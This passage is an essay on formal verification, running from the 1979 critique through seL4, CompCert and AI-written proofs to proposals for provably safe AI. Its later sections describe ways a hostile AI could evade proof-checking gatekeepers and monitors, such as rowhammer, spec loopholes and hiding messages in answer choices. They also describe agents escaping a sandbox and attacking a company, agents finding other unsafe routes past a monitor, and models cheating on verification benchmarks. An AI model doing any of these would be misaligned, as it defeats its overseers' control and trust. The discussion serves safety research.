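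De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also said in 1979 that no objective evidence showed verification to be as effective as testing. Student projects and work on a version for another processor turned up 16 defects in seL4's C code before the main proof about it began. The proof turned up 144 more. This is the kind of evidence they asked for, although the 16 came from ordinary use rather than a thorough search.

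Neither system handles billing or payroll, and both are small by commercial standards. People wrote both proofs and a machine checked them, so De Millo and colleagues were right for decades that no automatic verifier could do such work alone.

### Where the bugs in verified systems are

A team at the University of Utah independently tested CompCert with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. The team compiled each program with several compilers and ran the compiled versions. If one version gave a different answer from the rest, the compiler that produced it probably had a bug. The team reported 325 bugs in eleven compilers.

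CompCert had errors too. Six were in its front end, which had no proof, and one of those made a function return 0 instead of 1. In two other cases CompCert produced an instruction containing a number too large for the 16 bits available. CompCert's formal description of the processor left out that limit, so the proof could not catch the mistake. But the team found no errors in CompCert's middle stages of compilation, where they had found errors in every other compiler. By early 2011, after about six CPU-years of testing, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong code. A 2019 post on Lipton's blog, *a clever way to find compiler bugs*, relays the result.

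Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, searched three research systems in which several servers keep copies of the same data. They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed because it expected each client request to arrive in one piece |
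| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could report success for an incorrect program |
| Specifications | 2 | A specification allowed a duplicated request to take effect twice |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the work and looked specifically for errors in the protocols, but found none. Protocols are notoriously hard to get right, and such errors are common in unverified systems of this type. Three prototypes are a small sample, but the result agrees with Csmith's. The proofs worked where they applied, and the errors were in the assumptions around them. Those assumptions were concentrated in a few hundred lines of code, which makes them a good target for testing. A toolkit the team built to test them detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

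### What happens to a proof when the program changes

De Millo and colleagues wrote that there was no reason to believe a verification could transfer even to a program "one single line different from the original". They compared programs to a science-fiction story in which a time traveller changes the present by crushing a butterfly in the distant past.

The seL4 team kept track of what changes cost them. Small local edits, such as optimisations, always needed little new proof, roughly in proportion to their size. Other changes varied enormously:

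| Change to seL4 | Size of the change | Work on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| A new call that combines several existing ones | One day's work | Less than a person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months' work | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | Less than 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

The last row supports the butterfly comparison. The kernel now had to create and delete these permissions in the middle of other operations, which broke invariants that much of the old proof relied on. The team had to repair them throughout the kernel, which took 17% of the effort of the original proof, but they did not have to redo most of the proof. The number of invariants a change breaks predicts the effort better than the number of lines it touches.

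CompCert's proof has also lasted through years of development. The Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers* puts it at about 100,000 lines and six person-years by 2018, roughly double Leroy's figures. But *Technical Perspective*, a commentary published with Leroy's article, warns that a proof five or six times the size of the compiler makes significant changes difficult. De Millo and colleagues' 1979 argument would have been stronger if they had said that proofs make change difficult.

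### How AI has altered the cost

Language models may remove much of that expense. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, gave models formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, whose verifier finds much of the proof automatically, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean, where the model has to guide the proof itself. On an older type of task, in which the model only has to add the proof to an existing Dafny program, the best result had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

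Most of these tasks involve a single function. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ALGOVERI* that easy problems had inflated the scores. They wrote matching specifications for 77 textbook algorithms in all three languages. GPT-5.3 Codex solved 43% in Dafny and 12% in each of the others. The difficulty resembles the one with seL4. Proving that one rearrangement of a search tree keeps its items in order is fairly easy, but proving that inserting an item is correct requires showing that the whole tree stays balanced.

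Operating systems are harder still. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes two reasoning models that recognised a theorem as part of the seL4 proof but could not correctly use the proof command that the seL4 proof relies on there. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) points out that the usual tests for Coq barely cover programs that do several things at once or share memory. But models have improved much since the earlier of these results. After Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, length and tedium are no longer good reasons to expect that nobody will produce a proof.

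Also in September, *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) applied verification to 500 real problems that users had reported in large Python projects. An AI system modelled only the new or changed code in a language built for proofs, and described each unchanged function that this code calls with an axiom, a statement the proof takes for granted. The researchers then ran the real functions on many inputs to look for violations of the axioms. All 500 repairs now have machine-checked proofs. This is a practical answer to the argument from change, because an edit requires a proof only about the edited part. However, people have to rely on tests to check that the axioms are true and that the model matches the Python code.

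### What a specification leaves out

De Millo and colleagues observed that people's requirements are informal and programs are formal, so there must be a transition from one to the other, and "the transition itself must necessarily be informal".

Sorting a list of numbers shows how easily the transition goes wrong. An obvious specification says that each number in the output must be no larger than the next:

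out[i] ≤ out[i+1] for every position i except the last

A program that ignores its input and prints 0, 0, 0 meets this specification, and a proof assistant will rightly accept a proof that it does. The specification also has to say that the output contains the same numbers as the input. It is not enough to require the same length and to allow only numbers from the input, because a program could then turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 1. The missing condition is about how often each number occurs:

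count(v, out) = count(v, in) for every number v

Together the two conditions allow exactly one correct output for each input, but they do not limit how long the program may take. In *ALGOVERI*, Gemini-3 Flash wrote Dafny programs that passed the verifier for 56% of the problems, but the score fell to 40% after a second check for cheating and for failure to use the requested algorithm. Some models left out the step that makes a particular data structure fast.

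The same thing happens in practical work. In one *SWE-Proof* problem, a plotting library cut off part of a histogram. The specification for the repair requires every point to lie inside the frame and each side of the frame to touch a point. Without the second condition, a frame far larger than the histogram would satisfy the specification.

Sorting and compiling are unusually easy to specify. De Millo and colleagues mention a harder case, the payroll of the French national railway, which had more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for going uphill and another for going downhill. *Technical Perspective*, which is otherwise enthusiastic about verification, calls specification perhaps the biggest challenge and asks what it would even mean for a web browser to be correct. It proposes proving a few safety and security properties and revising them as people learn more about failures and attacks.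 This gives up on complete correctness, but it is far more useful than no proof. For example, the seL4 proof establishes that, if its assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or enters an endless loop. Almost anyone would want that, whatever else the specification says.

De Millo and colleagues also objected that a proof has value only if people derive the program and the specification independently. Suppose a programmer writes a sorting program that accidentally drops repeated numbers, so the proof fails. If she then weakens the specification to require only that each number in the input appear at least once in the output, the proof will succeed, but the mistake will be in both the program and the specification. Real projects do adjust both. The first stage of the seL4 proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the detailed one. About half related to bugs,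 and the team made the rest to ease the proof. Such changes weaken the evidence the proof provides but do not destroy it, because other people can still read the final specification and judge it.

The objection is more serious when one AI system writes both the program and its specification. Ma and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 4.8. It solved 85% of the problems without a formal specification and 95% with a correct one. When it had to write its own specification and prove its program against that, it did no better than with no specification. Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit, and most of those that failed covered only part of the required behaviour. The correct specifications had an advantage, since the system that prepared them could see the right repair and the hidden tests. But the result is what one would expect from the 1979 argument. A proof helps when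 the specification adds information about what people want, and a model that has misunderstood the request will probably repeat the misunderstanding in both the specification and the program.

### From the program to the machine

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Communications* that even with a perfect specification, no proof can establish what a physical machine will do. A proof can establish how a program behaves on an abstract machine, because that machine follows its rules by definition. But claims about how a real computer behaves are claims about cause and effect, which people can check only by observation.

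The proof about the line x := x + 1, for example, treats x as an ordinary whole number. On many machines that store x in 32 bits, adding 1 to 2,147,483,647 gives −2,147,483,648. A proof can allow for this by using a more accurate model of arithmetic, as CompCert's does. Fetzer's objection applies to that model too, because somebody has to find out whether the chip conforms to it.

McCarthy accepted that a verified program could fail because the machine broke down, its manual was wrong or the compiler contained an error. He thought that people could verify the hardware design and the compiler too. For programs that act on the world, he proposed two kinds of specification, with names from the philosophy of language. His example is a program that directs landings at an airport. Its "illocutionary" specification covers inputs and outputs, for instance that it clears an aircraft to land only after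 receiving a signal that the previous one has left the runway. Whether the program meets this specification is a purely mathematical question. Its "perlocutionary" specification is that the aircraft land safely, which also depends on sensors, radios and pilots following instructions. One can prove that the program meets this specification too, but only within a mathematical theory of how pilots and aircraft behave.

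McCarthy concedes Fetzer's logical point but denies that it is a special problem for verification. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge also relies on a theory of steel, and the calculation is still worth doing. McCarthy has the stronger argument, provided that people who verify programs say which theory they are using. They can also reduce the number of assumptions. The original seL4 proof assumed that the C compiler was correct, but Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, report a later proof that the kernel's binary code correctly implements the C code, though they still assume that the hardware works correctly.

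After decades of experience, Hoare (2009) wrote in *Retrospective* that he had got one thing "spectacularly wrong". He had expected testing to become less effective as programs grew, and had not seen that tests "test the programmer, not the program", driving careless people out of the profession. He said his basic mistake was to set up proof in opposition to testing. He had also heard many people predict that a deadly accident would convert industry to verification, but when a software error destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the managers' first response was to test more.

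Hoare says that hackers finally got industry interested in verification. They exploit weaknesses that no reasonable testing would reach. This undermines De Millo and colleagues' comparison of programs to bridges, which engineers make reliable without making them perfect. Reliability under normal use is a sensible goal if failures happen by chance, but an attacker looks for inputs that normal use never produces. Hoare still agreed with the 1979 paper about specifications, writing that verification "cannot protect against errors in the specification itself".

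### The *Titanic* effect

De Millo and colleagues claimed that the severity of a system's failure is "directly proportional" to its designer's belief that it cannot fail. Their evidence for this *Titanic* effect was Euclid, a programming language designed for verification. Its designers had written that they expected all Euclid programs to be verified, so they had made no special provision for handling errors at run time.

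The Ariane 5 accident is a better example, although it involved no formal proof. The official inquiry found that engineers had left a conversion between two number formats unprotected because they reasoned that the value could never get too large. That was true of Ariane 4, the rocket they wrote the software for. Ariane 5 flew a different path, the value got too large, and the main and backup computers, which ran the same software, both shut down.

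The evidence from verified systems is weaker. Some of the servers that Fonseca and colleagues examined crashed under ordinary network conditions that a more defensive program would have handled. But these were research prototypes, and nobody can tell from the bugs whether trust in the proof made the programmers careless or whether they had not finished the programs. Contrary to what De Millo and colleagues feared, the seL4 project maintains a suite of functional tests alongside its proof, partly to check code whose behaviour the proof assumes.

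## The same arguments applied to provably safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose to control powerful AI with the kind of proof that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought nobody would produce. Tegmark is a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro works at Beneficial AI Research. They are concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly anything a person can. They think training such a system to behave well is not enough, so they would treat it as untrusted and restrict what it can do in the world.

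### How the proposal works

In one of their examples, a terrorist group has an AI design a deadly virus and hires a laboratory to make its DNA. Laboratories do this with synthesis machines, which build a molecule from a sequence of letters. Under the proposal, the machine would not run without a proof of safety:

1. People write a safety specification that states formally what the machine may make.
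2. An AI system sends the machine a sequence, together with a formal proof that the sequence meets the specification.
3. A gatekeeper, a simple checker between the AI and the machine, checks the proof.
4. The machine makes the DNA only if the proof passes.

Write φ(s) for the statement that the sequence s meets the specification. The AI has to supply both s and a proof p, and the machine runs only if

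Check(p, φ(s)) = yes

If the checker works and its axioms are true, it cannot accept a proof of a false statement, no matter how the AI found s or what it was trying to achieve. Finding a proof may be very hard, but checking one takes little computation. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker that is only 300 lines of Python. They would let AI write programs and proofs, but never the checker. Because an attacker might open up the machine, they also want sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's secret keys.

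Tegmark and Omohundro want the same rule for AI programs. They would have the chips in data centres run only proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in 1998 and which comes with a proof that it meets a specification. This part of the plan is much more ambitious, because today's AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that these networks look far too messy to verify, but hope that other AI systems will extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. Tegmark (2023) describes a small success in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. He and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers, used an automatic method to turn it into Python, and proved that the resulting program adds all numbers correctly. But addition has a short, exact specification, unlike most tasks people use neural networks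 for.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Whether a DNA sequence is dangerous depends on what happens after the machine has made it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Tegmark and Omohundro co-wrote, therefore adds a world model, a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. For the synthesis machine, the model would have to describe what the DNA could do to people. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides auditable evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

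Dalrymple and colleagues also accept guarantees weaker than a proof that nothing will ever go wrong. The verifier may instead show that, according to the world model,

P(the system violates the specification) ≤ ε

where ε is a small number. They say that society should ideally decide together how much risk to accept. Their comparison is with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade. The 1979 remark that engineers never aim for perfection is a fair objection to Tegmark and Omohundro's talk of harm being impossible, but not to a limit on its probability.

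### What the critics take from 1979

Andrew Dickson published a detailed critique in 2024. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper, quotes and answers it in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing Python programs, gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone if companies build it with present knowledge, answer "No" to the question *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*

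| Objection | Who makes it | Closest earlier argument |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs are about symbols and not the world | Dickson, Yudkowsky and Soares | Fetzer's, from 1988 |
| The harms are too complex to model | Dickson, Hatfield-Dodds | 1979: real specifications are as long and peculiar as programs |
| Nobody has the data to start the model from | Dickson | New |
| AI will help with modelling only when it is already dangerous | Dickson | New |
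| Nobody can confirm that this machine is the one in the proof | Dickson | New, though close to Fetzer's |
| Neural networks are too large to verify | Hatfield-Dodds | 1979: working programs are too large |
| A world model only moves the problem | Hatfield-Dodds | 1979: the step from wishes to a specification is informal |
| Verified software cannot compete with machine learning | Hatfield-Dodds | New |

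None of these critics cites the 1979 paper, but an earlier sceptic does. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, Yampolskiy (2016) quotes De Millo, Lipton and Perlis on how mathematicians come to regard a theorem as established. He uses the passage to describe the mathematical community, not to argue against verifying AI. His argument there is that every checker must itself be checked, without end, so AI is "unverifiable and so potentially unsafe". That conclusion is too strong, since he also says that people can get as much assurance as they are willing to spend resources on.

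On the other side, Omohundro does cite the 1979 paper. In a reply to critics, he calls it a "tragic peak" of scepticism about formal methods and says it set computer science back by decades. The recollections about lost funding don't support a claim that strong. De Millo and Lipton's 2026 paper is about mathematics, but its objection that AI systems can exploit bugs in proof checkers also applies to gatekeepers, although a 300-line checker has much less code for an attacker to exploit than Lean does.

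The objection about the size of neural networks does not apply to the gatekeeper design, which checks only what the network proposes, but it does apply to the plan to turn networks into verified code. Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that such code would perform as well as machine learning. He adds that restricting AI to the role of a tool is unstable, because anyone can turn the tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer.

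### Which DNA sequences are safe

Tegmark and Omohundro wrote in 2023 that AI would not make biological designs "unless they were provably safe for humans". Hatfield-Dodds replied that this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson argued that one would have to simulate a virus in a whole human body over several years, whereas in 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

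Omohundro answers that he and Tegmark did not mean this. A biosafety board would draw up a whitelist L of approved sequences, and the specification would say only

φ(s): s is in L

This meets the objection, but it is narrower than the proposal in the 2023 text, which the critics had read correctly. The proof would now have to show that nobody can make the machine produce a sequence outside the list. That is hard, although looking up a sequence in the list is easy. For the software, it resembles what the seL4 team proved about its kernel. The board would handle the biology. Its members would have to read, criticise and revise the list, and laboratories that want a new sequence would have to wait for them.

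Ammann wants a machine that can judge new sequences with a deliberately cautious model. Let D be the set of viruses that can infect people, and M the set that the model flags. The model may flag far too many as long as it misses none:

D ⊆ M

No virus outside M can then infect people, however crude the model is. Ammann suggests comparing every protein in the virus with every protein on the surface of human cells. The model would flag the virus if any pair could let it into a cell. This test would also block some helpful gene therapies, and Ammann says the wider defence system built on it is too hard for now. The test is a good answer to Dickson because it needs neither a simulated body nor complete data about anyone's starting condition. But D ⊆ M is a claim about biology, so experiments have to support it. The test also ignores other harms, such as DNA that codes for a poison.

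David Manheim chose an easier case in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*. A neural network drives the car, and simpler verified code blocks any command that would break a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. This code runs on a verified operating-system core, and engineers measure how often the sensors fail. The rules require only that the car not cause a crash, because no car can prevent a reckless driver from hitting it. In effect,

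P(the car causes a crash) ≤ P(the sensors mislead it) + P(an assumption fails)

The assumptions include that other drivers obey the law and that no pedestrian jumps out too close for the car to stop. Somebody who hides a stop sign can still cause a crash, and Manheim relies on the criminal law to deal with that person. Relying on the law is reasonable for cars, since human drivers face the same danger, but it would not be enough for a DNA machine, which needs a gatekeeper because somebody may want to misuse it.

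### From the model to the machine

Dickson illustrates the gap between symbols and the world with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that bugs would not make the landing software fail, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an attack called rowhammer. One might prove from a computer's circuit diagram that a program cannot change a certain memory cell. But if the program rewrites the cells on either side quickly enough, the electrical disturbance changes the cell between them, even though the proof is still valid for the diagram. Fetzer's objection is more serious here than it was in 1988, because a hostile AI would search for whatever physical effect the proof's model leaves out.

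Ammann replies that engineers can watch for such errors. A monitor compares what happens with what the model predicts, and hands control to a simpler, more cautious system if the two disagree. This could work for an electrical grid, one of the uses Ammann recommends, but it would come too late if a machine had already released a virus. Ammann also says that the approach does not suit chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. These are large exceptions for an approach that Tegmark and Omohundro, in their subtitle, call "the only path to controllable AGI".

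Dickson also asks how the owner of a DNA machine could know that the machine is the one the proof describes. Ammann would use cryptography to tie each proof to a particular device, but the owner would still have to trust that nobody had altered the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro had already listed this as an open problem. They mention an attack in which someone hides a capacitor in a chip. A rare instruction charges the capacitor, which eventually opens a back door.

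### Whether AI will break whatever lacks a proof

Omohundro says that his critics have the argument backwards. He claims that a complex system without a proof is very likely to be unsafe and that powerful AI will find the system's weaknesses, not that proofs make safety easy. In their 2023 paper, Tegmark and Omohundro base this on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. They infer from this, and from the fact that a computer has only finitely many states, that if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it.

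This is correct for a machine that nothing outside can affect. One could list every state the machine can reach, and if none of them is bad, the list is a proof. But a machine with one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, so the list may be too long to write out, and there may be no short proof to replace it. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis made the same point about formal derivations. Failing to find a proof therefore does not show that a system has a hole. Omohundro proposes designing systems so that people or AI can verify them, much as Dijkstra told mathematicians to look for theorems with short proofs.

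Omohundro has a stronger case when he says that testing cannot replace proof. One successful attack shows that a program is unsafe, but no number of failed attacks shows that it is safe, because safety is a claim about every possible attack. In *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, Kang and Kim illustrate this with an incident from July 2026. OpenAI had tested and validated an isolated environment for its AI agents, but the agents escaped by combining several unknown flaws, and about 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Kang and Kim conclude that only a proof can assure safety, but that a proof moves the remaining risk elsewhere, for example to whether the definitions are adequate.

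A hostile AI could exploit those definitions. Omohundro suggests that an AI designing a bridge could prove that it had followed the engineers' design rules. Another participant in the discussion replied that those rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. Somebody who wanted it to collapse could probably follow every rule and still make it collapse. The sorting program that prints only zeros also meets its specification through a loophole, but a hostile AI would look for loopholes deliberately.

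An AI could also hide a harmful message in its choice among acceptable answers. If there are N acceptable answers, the choice can carry up to log₂ N bits. Ammann would require a second proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or refuse, so its choice would carry at most one bit.

### Certificates in place of experts

Omohundro also argues that proofs change whom people have to trust. People now rely on experts, who may be incompetent or corrupt. If a design comes with a proof certificate, anyone can run a program to check it. This answers the social-process argument directly, because a person could believe the result without waiting for a community to read the proof.

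He is right about the derivation, but a certificate for a DNA machine would prove only that the machine keeps to the whitelist. The owner would still need biologists to judge whether the whitelist is safe. Ammann makes the more modest claim that many different people can inspect an explicit specification and object to it. That is itself a social process, in which people read the specification instead of the proof. Fukui reaches a similar conclusion about mathematics, writing that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that acceptance is social but "wrong about where the social process would end up".

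### What cheap proofs have changed

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro divided producing verified software into four steps: discovering an algorithm, writing a specification, writing the program and proving that it meets the specification. They called the last two "the really hard steps" and expected AI to take them over soon. AI has largely taken over proving, as Claude's work on Fermat's Last Theorem shows. The effort needed to write proofs was a large part of the 1979 case, but it is now a much weaker objection to a gatekeeper.

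Tegmark and Omohundro wanted people to keep control of the specification, with help from AI, but this is still not easy. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) warns that reviewing and testing specifications now matters more than ever. Dickson had already granted that AI would help with proofs, but thought its help with models and specifications might come too late. Ammann is more hopeful, and expects AI assistants to find gaps in a draft specification by producing surprising counterexamples, while people remain in charge of the text.

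The little evidence so far favours Dickson. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of AI agents, which use a language model to plan and carry out a series of actions. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A gatekeeper using one of the incorrect translations would reliably enforce the wrong rule.

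In one study of agents that carry out transactions for users, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax". Part of the difficulty is that most monitors check single actions or a few steps at a time, while a series of acceptable actions can add up to a harmful plan. A DNA machine that checked each order separately could likewise approve two orders that are dangerous only in combination.

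Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main claims the lowest rating for certainty, since each rests on only one or two studies. The monitor in the transaction study also relied on heuristics, so a gatekeeper that required a proof for every action might let fewer unsafe actions through. Such a gatekeeper would still need a specification that covers whole plans and captures what people mean. Dantas and colleagues found no method that checks soundly and completely, handles large tasks, preserves the meaning of a request and leaves the agent useful.
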